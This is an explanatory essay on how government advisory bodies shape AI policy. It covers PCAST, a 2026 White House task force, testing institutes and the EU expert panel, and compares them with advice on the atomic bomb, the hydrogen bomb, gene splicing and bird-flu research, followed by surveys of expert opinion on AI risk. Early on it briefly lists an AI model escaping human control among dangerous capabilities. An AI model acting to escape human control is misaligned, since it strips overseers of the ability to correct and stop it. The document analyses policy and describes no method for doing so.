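# How government expert advisers constrain or accelerate AI development

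## What government expert advisory bodies are and what they can do

On 15 October 2026, a White House task force on artificial intelligence (AI) held its first official meeting, adopted its charter and started a 120-day countdown. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force would commission a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel that advises the president on science policy. The study is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of AI models. The government will not have to follow any of its recommendations.

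An advisory body is a group or office that a government has formally asked for expert advice but that cannot make the decision itself. American federal agencies reported 1,021 advisory committees in the 2023 fiscal year, according to *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024). Statutes required 58 percent of them, and presidential directives accounted for 3 percent. A government may set up a committee for its expertise or for other reasons, such as moving a controversial choice out of "a highly charged political arena", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Creating a Federal Advisory Committee in the Executive Branch*.

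Governments seeking advice on AI mostly want to know about frontier models, which are the most capable models at a given time, and their dangerous capabilities. Dangerous capabilities are abilities that could cause severe harm, such as attacking computer networks, helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control.

### Six kinds of advisory body

A standing council advises a leader across a whole field. President Trump re-created the American example, PCAST, in January 2025 through the executive order *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025). The order allows up to 24 members, and the president picks those from outside the government. They serve without pay. The council was to lapse after two years unless the president extended it, and an order of 29 September 2025 continued it, according to the Federal Register (2025). PCAST's *Meeting Minutes*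 (2024) describe a livestreamed session under President Biden at which the council debated a report on AI in research. When the council issues a public report, Title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Government Organization and Employees*, requires the president to tell Congress within a year what he proposes to do about it, or why he will do nothing.

A temporary commission has a set question and a deadline. The task force that turned to PCAST is one, although officials run it rather than outside scholars. Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it with three other officials, all of whom report to the president and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. ("Super Intelligence" has been the administration's official name for AI since September 2026; elsewhere the term means AI far beyond human ability.) The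 White House published an account of the first meeting. It is unclear whether anyone must respond to the group's report. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the group has no statutory authority. The American law on advisory committees requires a reply, but it does not cover bodies made up entirely of federal officials. However, Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* also lists outside participants, including the former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, so the law may apply.

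Testing institutes, a newer kind of body, are government units that test AI models and report what the models can do. Examples are the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, whose findings are not binding. CAISSI belongs to the Commerce Department, so the executive branch chooses its director, and in April 2026 one director lost the job within days of getting it. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) describes a unit that has since stopped publishing its research.

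A statutory panel is an advisory body created by a law that also fixes its tasks. The European Union's AI Act provides for one, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed its 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel can vote by simple majority to issue a qualified alert, a formal warning about a general-purpose AI model. Under the Commission's *Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), the panel sends the alert to the Commission's AI Office through a secure channel. The Commission may then investigate the model, but the Act does not require it to.

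A personal adviser is an individual whom a leader trusts. The venture capitalist David Sacks was one as Trump's first "AI czar" and left when his term as a special government employee ran out, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Such an adviser doesn't have to publish a report, and the leader doesn't have to respond to advice that the public never sees. Some governments have made the job a permanent office. *Science Advice to Governments* (Wilsdon, Allen and Paulavets, 2014) dates the first US presidential science adviser to 1957 and Britain's first government-wide chief scientific adviser to 1964. People also move between these settings. Sacks now co-chairs PCAST, and Clayton said that he would lead the new risk study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

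International panels advise many governments at once. In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created one for AI, called the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Secretary-General proposes its 40 members and the Assembly appoints them. The panel publishes a yearly summary of the evidence but is not allowed to prescribe policy, so no government has to respond.

### Advice, decision and delegated power

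Under the U.S. Code, advisory committees exist "solely for advisory functions", and only the president or a federal officer may decide what the government does about their recommendations. The same passage allows exceptions where a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise, so Congress or the president can give a committee the authority to decide certain matters itself.

CAISSI has less power over AI models than the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has over cars. The safety administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards that manufacturers must meet. CAISSI can test a model, but no law lets it set binding standards or keep a model off the market. The task force is harder to classify because one of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court. He has that power through the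 commission, not the task force. Clayton told CNBC that the commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing by AI companies.

The EU panel's role falls between advising and deciding. Its members cannot fine a company or order a model's withdrawal, but they can issue a qualified alert about a specific danger to officials who have those powers. Officials may leave an ordinary report unread, but if they ignore a formal alert, they must consider that it may later become public.

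Advisers also gain leverage when the government has a duty to reply to them, though the American version of this duty is narrow. It applies only to public reports. PCAST's members can receive security clearances to advise on classified matters, but a secret report on, for example, an AI model's use in biological weapons would not trigger the one-year deadline for a reply. A president can also reject every recommendation and still comply with the law by giving "reasons for inaction".

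It is unclear which committees the duty to reply covers. A statute created the National AI Advisory Committee, which NAIAC (2025) describes as having a mandate to advise the president and the White House. It must report to the president and many congressional committees at least once every three years. The U.S. Code defines a presidential advisory committee as one that advises the president, which would seem to include it. Stuessy and Marchsteiner, however, class as presidential only those committees that a presidential directive created, and they find no similar duty to reply to the rest. On their reading, nobody has to reply to the National AI Advisory Committee's reports.

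Advisory bodies have no power to decide, so much of their influence comes from publicity. Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 partly so that the public could learn what committees recommended and on what information. Committees under the Act must have a fair balance of viewpoints, announce meetings at least 15 days ahead, keep detailed minutes and generally meet in public. They may close a meeting that would disclose trade secrets, an important exemption when the subject is a company's unreleased model. The rules do not apply to subcommittees that report only to a parent committee. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that some committees had not met the requirements for minutes.

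### Constraining and accelerating advice

Advisers give constraining advice when they urge a government to delay, limit, test or forbid some development or use of AI, and accelerating advice when they urge it to fund, deregulate or speed up AI development or use. In November 2024 a congressional commission gave accelerating advice when it proposed a push for superintelligence modelled on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025) discussed that proposal alongside a paper by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and two AI executives, who warned that such a race for superintelligence could provoke a pre-emptive strike.

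These labels fit individual recommendations better than whole reports. Much of *Supercharging Research*, the report PCAST debated in April 2024, promoted the use of AI in science. GovCIO Media's *White House Science Advisors Tout Advances in AI Research* noted that the report also emphasized the importance of trustworthy AI.

A council's founding purpose also doesn't determine what it will recommend. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025) tasked the present council with spearheading innovation and competitiveness. Twenty-one months later, the task force asked the same council about danger. The council could respond by recommending both compulsory testing and more federal money, and each recommendation would need to be judged separately.

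Some advice is a factual finding that does not by itself favor constraining or accelerating AI development. For example, a testing institute may report that a model broke into a simulated network in a third of its attempts. One minister may take this as a reason to delay the model's release, and another as a reason to give it to the country's own cyber defenders first.

### Pielke, Jasanoff and Haas on scientific advice

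Scholars have argued for decades about what advisers should do with facts of this sort. In his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguished four roles. Suppose a minister must decide how to handle an AI model that finds flaws in software. A pure scientist publishes research on such models and leaves the minister to find it. A science arbiter answers the minister's factual questions, such as how often the model succeeds and against which systems. An issue advocate argues for one option, perhaps a ban on release. An honest broker sets out the available options, such as full release, access for a few vetted users or a delay, and explains the likely consequences of each.

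Pielke objects to advocacy only when an adviser presents a preference as though the science dictated it. Wilsdon and colleagues similarly warn that advisers lose trust if they move from brokering into advocacy without saying so. They also doubt that facts can settle a dispute about values, and cite climate change and genetically modified crops as disputes that more data did not resolve. AI raises disputes of this kind too. For example, scientists cannot measure how much risk of a catastrophe a country should accept for faster growth.

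Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, gives reason to think that the roles are harder to separate than Pielke's scheme suggests. *The Fifth Branch* (1990), her study of the scientists who advise American regulators of chemicals, drugs and food, argues that advisers and officials negotiate the border between science and policy case by case, rather than finding it ready-made. Whatever they label "science" becomes the experts' business and largely escapes political challenge.

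Experimenters can measure how much further novices get towards building a biological weapon with a chatbot than without it, but somebody has to decide how large a difference counts as "meaningful" help. If the scientific panel decides, it is making policy. Jasanoff later used the term "civic epistemology" for the habits by which a society builds, tests and disputes expert claims. These habits help to explain why governments can give different weight to similar evidence.

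In a 1992 article, the political scientist Peter Haas argued that experts can move several governments in the same direction through epistemic communities. These are networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share certain values, beliefs about causes, tests of what counts as valid knowledge, and a policy goal. Leaders facing a new and uncertain problem turn to these experts to learn where their own interests lie. If members of the network hold posts in several countries, those countries' policies tend to converge. Haas had seen this in the Mediterranean clean-up, where ecologists in rival states pressed for much the same measures.

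AI specialists are only partly an epistemic community. They share methods, and many share a worry about losing control of advanced systems, but they often disagree about cause and effect. Schmidt and his co-authors argued that rival states would sabotage any attempt to build superintelligence, and that this threat would deter such attempts. Experts at the research organisation RAND replied that cloud computing leaves few central sites for a saboteur to hit. A leader who hears both arguments still does not know where the national interest lies, and can pick whichever one suits existing policy.

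### Why AI is hard for advisory bodies

Older advisory systems could usually find independent experts in universities and public laboratories. For frontier models, a handful of companies hold most of the expertise and nearly all of the direct evidence, so governments must choose whether to appoint advisers from those companies, and either choice has drawbacks. The US appoints them to PCAST, whose appointees included Jensen Huang, Lisa Su and Mark Zuckerberg, then the heads of Nvidia, AMD and Meta, according to TweakTown's *Meet the White House's 'Avengers' team tasked with keeping the US safe*. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reported that members of the EU's panel may not work for an AI provider or hold a contract with one. The American members know the industry from within but have a great deal of money at stake in the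 advice they give, while the European members have no such stake but depend on what the companies disclose.

Government testing could in principle close that gap, but CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The Associated Press also reports that AI companies can limit the access of the independent evaluators they invite in, or dismiss them. The task force wants laboratories to warn the government early about breaches and other failures, according to a White House account carried by NDTV. This would help, but the company responsible for a failure would still be the first to report it.

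Even testers with full access have trouble testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks without a person prompting each step. There is no standard way to test how safely agents act. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent testing, told the Associated Press that checking only the final result can miss a serious mistake along the way.

Advisory bodies can also be too slow to keep up with AI development. By mid-November 2026, about a month into the task force's 120 days, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released new models, according to the commentator Zvi's *AI #195*. A risk study based on tests of the models available in October would already describe an earlier generation. Several more generations could appear during the year the president has to reply to a public report, and the National AI Advisory Committee's three-year reporting cycle seems suited to a slower-moving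 technology.

Governments can respond by building quicker and looser bodies, as Britain has done, but this brings instability. Britain's AI Council, founded in 2019, stopped meeting in 2023 when the responsible department moved to ad hoc advice. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was launched in 2018 with hopes of becoming a statutory body, but the government renamed it in 2024 and absorbed it into the civil service a year later. The Institute for Government's *Government and academia* traces both histories and finds that constant reorganisation makes experts harder to recruit and keep, and makes officials less likely to take their advice.

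## Advice on the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb, gene splicing and dangerous viruses

Governments asked scientists for advice on dangerous technologies long before frontier models existed, and declassified papers now show much of that advice. Four cases from physics and biology ended very differently. A British committee sped up work on the atomic bomb in 1941. American advisers tried to stop the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and failed. Biologists in the 1970s paused some gene-splicing experiments until they agreed on safety rules. In 2012, an American biosecurity board reversed its advice to withhold parts of two papers on bird flu.

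### The MAUD Committee and the atomic bomb

In spring 1940 the British government asked a secret group of scientists, the MAUD Committee, whether anyone could build a uranium bomb. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, had calculated that a surprisingly small amount of the isotope uranium-235 would explode. The *Report by M.A.U.D. Committee on the Use of Uranium for a Bomb* followed in July 1941. The members wrote that they had started "with more skepticism than belief" and changed their minds.

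They estimated that a bomb containing about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. A plant making enough for three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, and the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. They urged the government to give the work the highest priority and to extend its collaboration with the United States. Nobody could test the principle on a small scale, so the government would have to plan a factory based on calculations and laboratory work.

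The MAUD Committee feared that Germany was working on the same weapon, but its evidence was weak. It knew that Germany had gone to great trouble to secure heavy water, but acknowledged that heavy water had turned out to have little immediate military use. It argued more convincingly that any capable physicist would probably think of the same approach. It added that the effort would be worthwhile even if the war ended first, because no country would risk being without such a weapon. Allied investigators learned in late 1944 that Germany had never come close to building a bomb.

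The committee was right that a bomb would work, but its estimates were far too optimistic. One member, Patrick Blackett, had objected to the timetable. The United States exploded the first bomb in July 1945. Its plant for separating uranium by gaseous diffusion, the method the committee recommended, cost about $500 million. The committee had estimated £5 million, then worth about $20 million. The American plant was larger than the one the committee had in mind, but that explains only part of the difference.

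Winston Churchill, supported by his personal scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, put the question to his chiefs of staff at the end of August 1941, and they backed the project within days. The effect on the United States mattered more. American scientists had been in contact with the committee since the autumn of 1940, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, but most American work was aimed at producing energy. OSTI's *The MAUD Report*, a US Department of Energy history, describes how a draft of the British report reached Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, in July 1941, days after he had received a disappointing study from the National Academy of Sciences. On 9 October Bush took the British findings to President Roosevelt, who told him to find out what a bomb would require. By 6 November the National Academy of Sciences (1941) had produced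 another report, this time on an explosive.

The timing supports the claim that the committee changed American policy. The American programme changed direction after the committee's finding but before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December. American physicists might have reached the same conclusion unaided, but probably later. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British project, thought that without the committee the war might well have ended before anyone dropped an atomic bomb.

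### The General Advisory Committee and the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, earlier than most American officials had expected. Several American physicists, among them Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, wanted to respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee whether to start one. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, chaired the committee. Eight of its nine members met on 29 and 30 October.

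None of the eight committee members would endorse a high-priority programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Their report (General Advisory Committee, 1949) explained that a fission bomb would have to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, probably with the help of tritium, which is heavier still. Only a test explosion could confirm that a design worked. The members thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of success within five years, but they objected to the bomb because its power had no limit except the difficulty of delivering it, and because using it would mean exterminating civilians.

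In the same report, the committee also recommended accelerating some weapons work. It wanted studies of how to expand production of fissionable material and more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. It also supported "boosters", which use a little tritium to make a fission bomb more powerful. The members were thus proposing a stronger fission arsenal in place of the Super.

The advisers disagreed about how firmly the United States should renounce the hydrogen bomb. Six members, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, signed a majority annex stating that a super bomb "should never be produced". They doubted that the Soviet Union would have one within a decade. If it did, they argued, the American stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. They concluded that building a hydrogen bomb would not add to deterrence and that holding back might set an example.

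Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed the minority annex, which used harsher moral language than the majority and called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". However, they tied American restraint to an international pledge. The president would declare the programme wrong and invite other nations to promise not to develop such weapons. They thought the United States could probably detect another country's test even without inspectors. The majority wanted an unqualified commitment, whereas Fermi and Rabi's proposal would have let the president change course if the Soviet Union refused the pledge.

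The commissioners split three to two. Chairman David Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed the programme, while Lewis Strauss and Gordon Dean favoured it. They usually decided themselves whether to develop a new type of weapon, but the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* records that they told the president they could not finally resolve this question. The General Advisory Committee met again in early December, and no member changed his position.

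By then Truman had referred the hydrogen bomb decision to a special committee made up of Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had advised that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the bomb if the United States did not. Influential members of Congress were pressing for it, and the story had reached the newspapers. On 31 January 1950 the committee recommended going ahead, although Lilienthal voiced doubts. A State Department official later recounted that the meeting with Truman lasted about seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, was told they could, and concluded that he had no choice.

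Historians still argue over whether the scientists were right to oppose the hydrogen bomb. The physicist Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that they were basically right, because the United States could have relied safely on its fission arsenal while it waited. But the committee had underestimated the Soviet programme. The Soviet Union exploded a partly thermonuclear device in 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in 1955, three years after the first American test. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet weapons, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness. Oppenheimer stopped opposing the bomb after Teller's 1951 work showed how to build it, according to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*.

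In 1954, Oppenheimer was questioned about his advice at a government hearing on whether to restore his suspended security clearance. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* printed parts of the questioning. The commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, quoted the majority annex, and Oppenheimer conceded that it had opposed the whole programme, not just a crash effort. Robb also challenged his claim that the committee had been unanimous. The absent member, Glenn Seaborg, had written to Oppenheimer beforehand that he could not conclude the United States should hold back.

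The hearing board voted two to one against Oppenheimer, and the commission upheld the result four to one. The Energy Department vacated the commission's decision in 2022. The commission's majority had cited his character and associations, not his views on the bomb, but any scientist advising the government after 1954 knew that a frank written opinion could be used as evidence against its author.

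### Asilomar and the rules for gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium related to those in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread, and he held off. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would give them DNA from animal viruses.

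The letter came from a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, but the academy could not order anyone to stop. Researchers complied because the people asking were the leaders of their field and had postponed their own work too. The signatories also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to create an advisory committee and write guidelines.

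About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to end the general pause and match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Laboratories would use physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside. The participants advised against a few of the most dangerous experiments altogether.

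Scientists decided whether to resume the research, but NIH turned their agreement into rules. Its new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met the day after the conference, and in June 1976 NIH issued guidelines that its grant holders had to follow. An institution that broke them could lose its funding. In 1981 NIH withdrew grants from Martin Cline, a Los Angeles researcher who had tried recombinant DNA on patients abroad without approval. Companies did not depend on NIH money, but many followed the guidelines voluntarily. Congress considered several bills that would have applied to everyone but passed none.

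NIH began to relax the rules in the late 1970s, as experiments accumulated without the feared accidents. Nobody could have known in 1974 that the dangers that worried the biologists would largely not appear. The organisers also kept the agenda narrow, setting aside biological weapons and wider ethical questions, and Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private.

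The guidelines have lasted half a century, but the committee no longer exists. NIH turned it into a broader committee on new biotechnologies in 2019. The health department ended that committee in June 2025 and listed the move as a cost saving, according to Abrams (2026) in *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*, a critical study for the consumer group Public Citizen. NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that would cover all biological hazards and lighten the rules for low-risk work.

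### NSABB and the bird flu papers

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on biological research that others could misuse. In autumn 2011 it examined two unpublished papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that kills many of the people it infects but rarely spreads from person to person. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects.

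In December the board advised the authors and journals to publish the general findings but leave out details that would let someone recreate the viruses. It had no power to make them comply. Health officials also could not get the missing details to the laboratories that needed them, because the government had not yet set up a legal and practical system for sharing them with selected people.

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March 2012, after the authors had revised the papers and presented more data to the World Health Organization. In its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board unanimously supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper once some scientific corrections had been made.

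The majority concluded that the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought that the data could help officials spot dangerous strains in birds, and that censorship could damage the cooperation on which flu surveillance depends. The six members in the minority believed that Fouchier's virus did spread between ferrets and seemed about as lethal as the natural strain. They also doubted that existing surveillance was good enough to make use of the data on the mutations.

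The new evidence partly explains the reversal. Kawaoka told Scientific American, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, that he thought the board had come to understand the value of his work for public health. But the day before the vote was announced, the government had also issued its first policy requiring agencies to review the risks of research on 15 pathogens and toxins, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. Michael Osterholm, one of the six, complained to NIH that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the outcome, which NIH denied. The health secretary accepted the recommendations on 20 April, and both papers appeared within about two months.

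The debate shifted from whether to publish such research to whether to fund it. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu samples at government laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, often called "gain-of-function" experiments. NSABB advised on what should replace the pause. In December 2017, the health department lifted the pause and introduced a framework for a panel to review proposals before they were funded. Only a handful of projects went through that review.

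After the COVID-19 pandemic, the board recommended merging the separate policies into one (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2023). Its draft would have covered work "reasonably anticipated" to create a dangerous pathogen, but virologists quoted in Connecticut Public's *When is it OK to make germs worse in a lab?* (2023) said they often cannot predict an experiment's result. The Biden administration issued a stricter policy in May 2024. A congressional committee approved a bill to give the funding decisions to an independent panel, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024).

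President Trump went further in May 2025 with an executive order to end federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The White House missed its own deadline for a detailed policy, and Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay. The United States Government (2026) issued the policy on 20 July 2026. It forbids federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more harmful in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist vaccines, if this could seriously harm society. For borderline projects, agencies must consult a new independent review body, which they had 90 days to establish. That body makes a recommendation, but the agency decides. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

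In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay for a group that campaigns against such experiments, Wain-Hobson (2026) interprets the ban as covering work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban's broad definitions would hold back preparations for future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Advisers had spent years designing ways to review this research, but the ban resulted more from a presidential order and the political fight over whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory than from any vote of the board.

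### Rivals, levers, agreement and secrecy

| Case | Rival believed close | Main lever | Agreement among experts | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1941 | Germany | Government money, factories and scientists | Strong on feasibility, one dissent on timing | Secret |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949 | Soviet Union | The president's control of the weapons programme | Advisers united against a crash programme; other physicists in favour | Secret report, amid press leaks |
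| Gene splicing, 1974–76 | None | NIH grants | Broad, with some prominent doubters | Open, with reporters present |
| Bird flu papers, 2011–12 | No race, but fear of misuse | NIH grants; none over journals | 12 to 6 on the disputed paper | Closed meeting, published findings |

Both nuclear programmes sped up when leaders believed a rival was close, although only one of the rivals was. Nobody at Asilomar was discussing an enemy's programme, but the Soviet government had just begun a secret effort to use the new genetics in weapons. If Washington had known, American biologists might have found a pause much harder to defend.

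On this point AI is closest to the hydrogen bomb. An American president who believes that China can build a dangerous system may decide, as Truman did about the Soviet Union, that the United States must build one too. However, the General Advisory Committee reported that the hydrogen bomb had no known civilian use, so renouncing it would have cost the economy nothing. Holding back a frontier model means giving up products and medical research as well as a weapon. Fermi and Rabi, who proposed an international pledge not to build the hydrogen bomb, also expected to detect a Soviet test from far away. Training an AI model causes no explosion or fallout, so a similar pledge on AI would need inspections or some other means of checking.

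Biologists complied mainly because they could lose their research funding, and that threat worked at Asilomar partly because there was hardly any industry to resist it. Genentech, the first company built on gene splicing, was founded 14 months after the conference. AI companies already have customers and investors, and they pay for frontier models mostly with private money, so the threat of losing a research grant would mean little to them. Even in biology, the threat doesn't reach institutions that take no federal money. In a footnote to the 2026 policy, the government acknowledged that it would need new legislation to stop dangerous research at every American institution.

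AI has a physical bottleneck that gene splicing lacked. Just as the MAUD Committee's bomb needed a factory, training a frontier model takes large data centres full of specialised chips, and governments can regulate or withhold both. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, the problem is closer to the one NSABB faced, because anyone can copy the weights and no one can recall the copies. Companies can avoid this by keeping a model on their own servers and admitting only vetted users, the kind of controlled access that the board wanted in 2012 but could not get.

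Agreement among advisers did not determine whether officials followed their advice. Truman overruled the General Advisory Committee, whose attending members had all opposed a crash programme, while the health secretary accepted the advice of a board that had split two to one. It helped that the board's majority recommended what the researchers and journals already wanted to do. The committee was asking a president to renounce a weapon just after his main rival had caught up. AI experts who recommend delay face a similar difficulty, and they are more divided than the committee was.

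Advisers on AI have better ways to settle some factual disputes than advisers on the atomic and hydrogen bombs had. In 1941 and 1949 nobody could be sure that a bomb would work without building one, whereas AI developers can train smaller models first and test each new one before release. The bird flu dispute suggests that testing will not settle everything, because all 18 voting members of NSABB read the same manuscript and heard from its author but still disagreed about whether the virus was dangerous.

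Secrecy kept the General Advisory Committee from appealing to the public. It asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement about the Super, but most of its report stayed secret until 1974. Secrecy also failed to protect the MAUD Committee's conclusions, which Soviet intelligence obtained in the autumn of 1941. AI is more open in one respect, since outsiders can test any model that a company releases, though not the models it keeps for internal use, which may be the most capable.

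In June 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed an open letter asking Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA orders, because AI could help people without expert training obtain biological weapons. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the new policy is less strict about AI than about laboratory work. Scientists may generally still use federal money to design a dangerous pathogen on a computer, but not if they propose to make it. The White House science office will convene a group of officials to monitor the use of AI in biology.

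## How the choice of advisers shapes the advice

In 2012, the American biosecurity board voted 12 to 6 to publish the disputed bird flu paper. Appointing different people to four of the seats could have reversed the result. AI experts also disagree widely, and many have published their views. A government that knows those views can largely determine the advice it gets by choosing who gives it.

### How far apart AI experts are

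AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its latest results in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. It asked researchers how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the mean was 18 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent at 25 percent or more.

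*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 percent of the 1,321 answers from the 2023 survey of AI researchers ran from 0 to 70 percent. More than 60 researchers therefore put the risk at zero, and more than 60 put it at 70 percent or more. A minister could fill a ten-member panel from either group, and every member would be a published AI researcher.

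Researchers were just as divided over the speed of development. When AI Impacts asked what global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose a faster pace, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one.

Some of this spread may come from the survey itself. Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts invited replied. The survey probably also reached too few researchers at the leading companies, because they now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to compile its list. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, refused to take part in the 2023 round. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many questions were written from the perspective of people who already feared extinction. AI Impacts responded in its *FAQ* that four differently worded questions had produced similar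 medians.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the report on the 2023 round, found that 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. An open question can give a very different impression. Portfolio cites another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, since someone can think a catastrophe fairly likely and still worry more about something else, but a government could quote either one to justify its choice of advisers.

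The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. In spring 2026 it asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert's date as 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century, with a one-in-four chance by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065. The range from 2039 to 2065 shows how unsure a typical expert is, not how much the experts disagree.

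*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and about half to disagreement between experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. The middle half of the experts answered between 30 and 81 percent, while a tenth of all the experts said 10 percent or less and another tenth said 95 percent or more.

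Experts disagree on whether AGI is still to come. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online in October 2026, and that 22 percent said AGI already existed while 4 percent said nobody could ever build it. The sample is too small to measure the field, but a government could easily recruit a committee from either group.

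Expert panels can also disagree. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. These estimates are hard to reconcile, because the second group sounds less alarmed even though it considered a much lower threshold for deaths and 20 more years.

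The same institute's panel was even less worried about the worst outcomes. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progresses slowly and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. An adviser's estimate of the danger therefore depends heavily on how fast she expects AI to progress, and experts disagree about that too.

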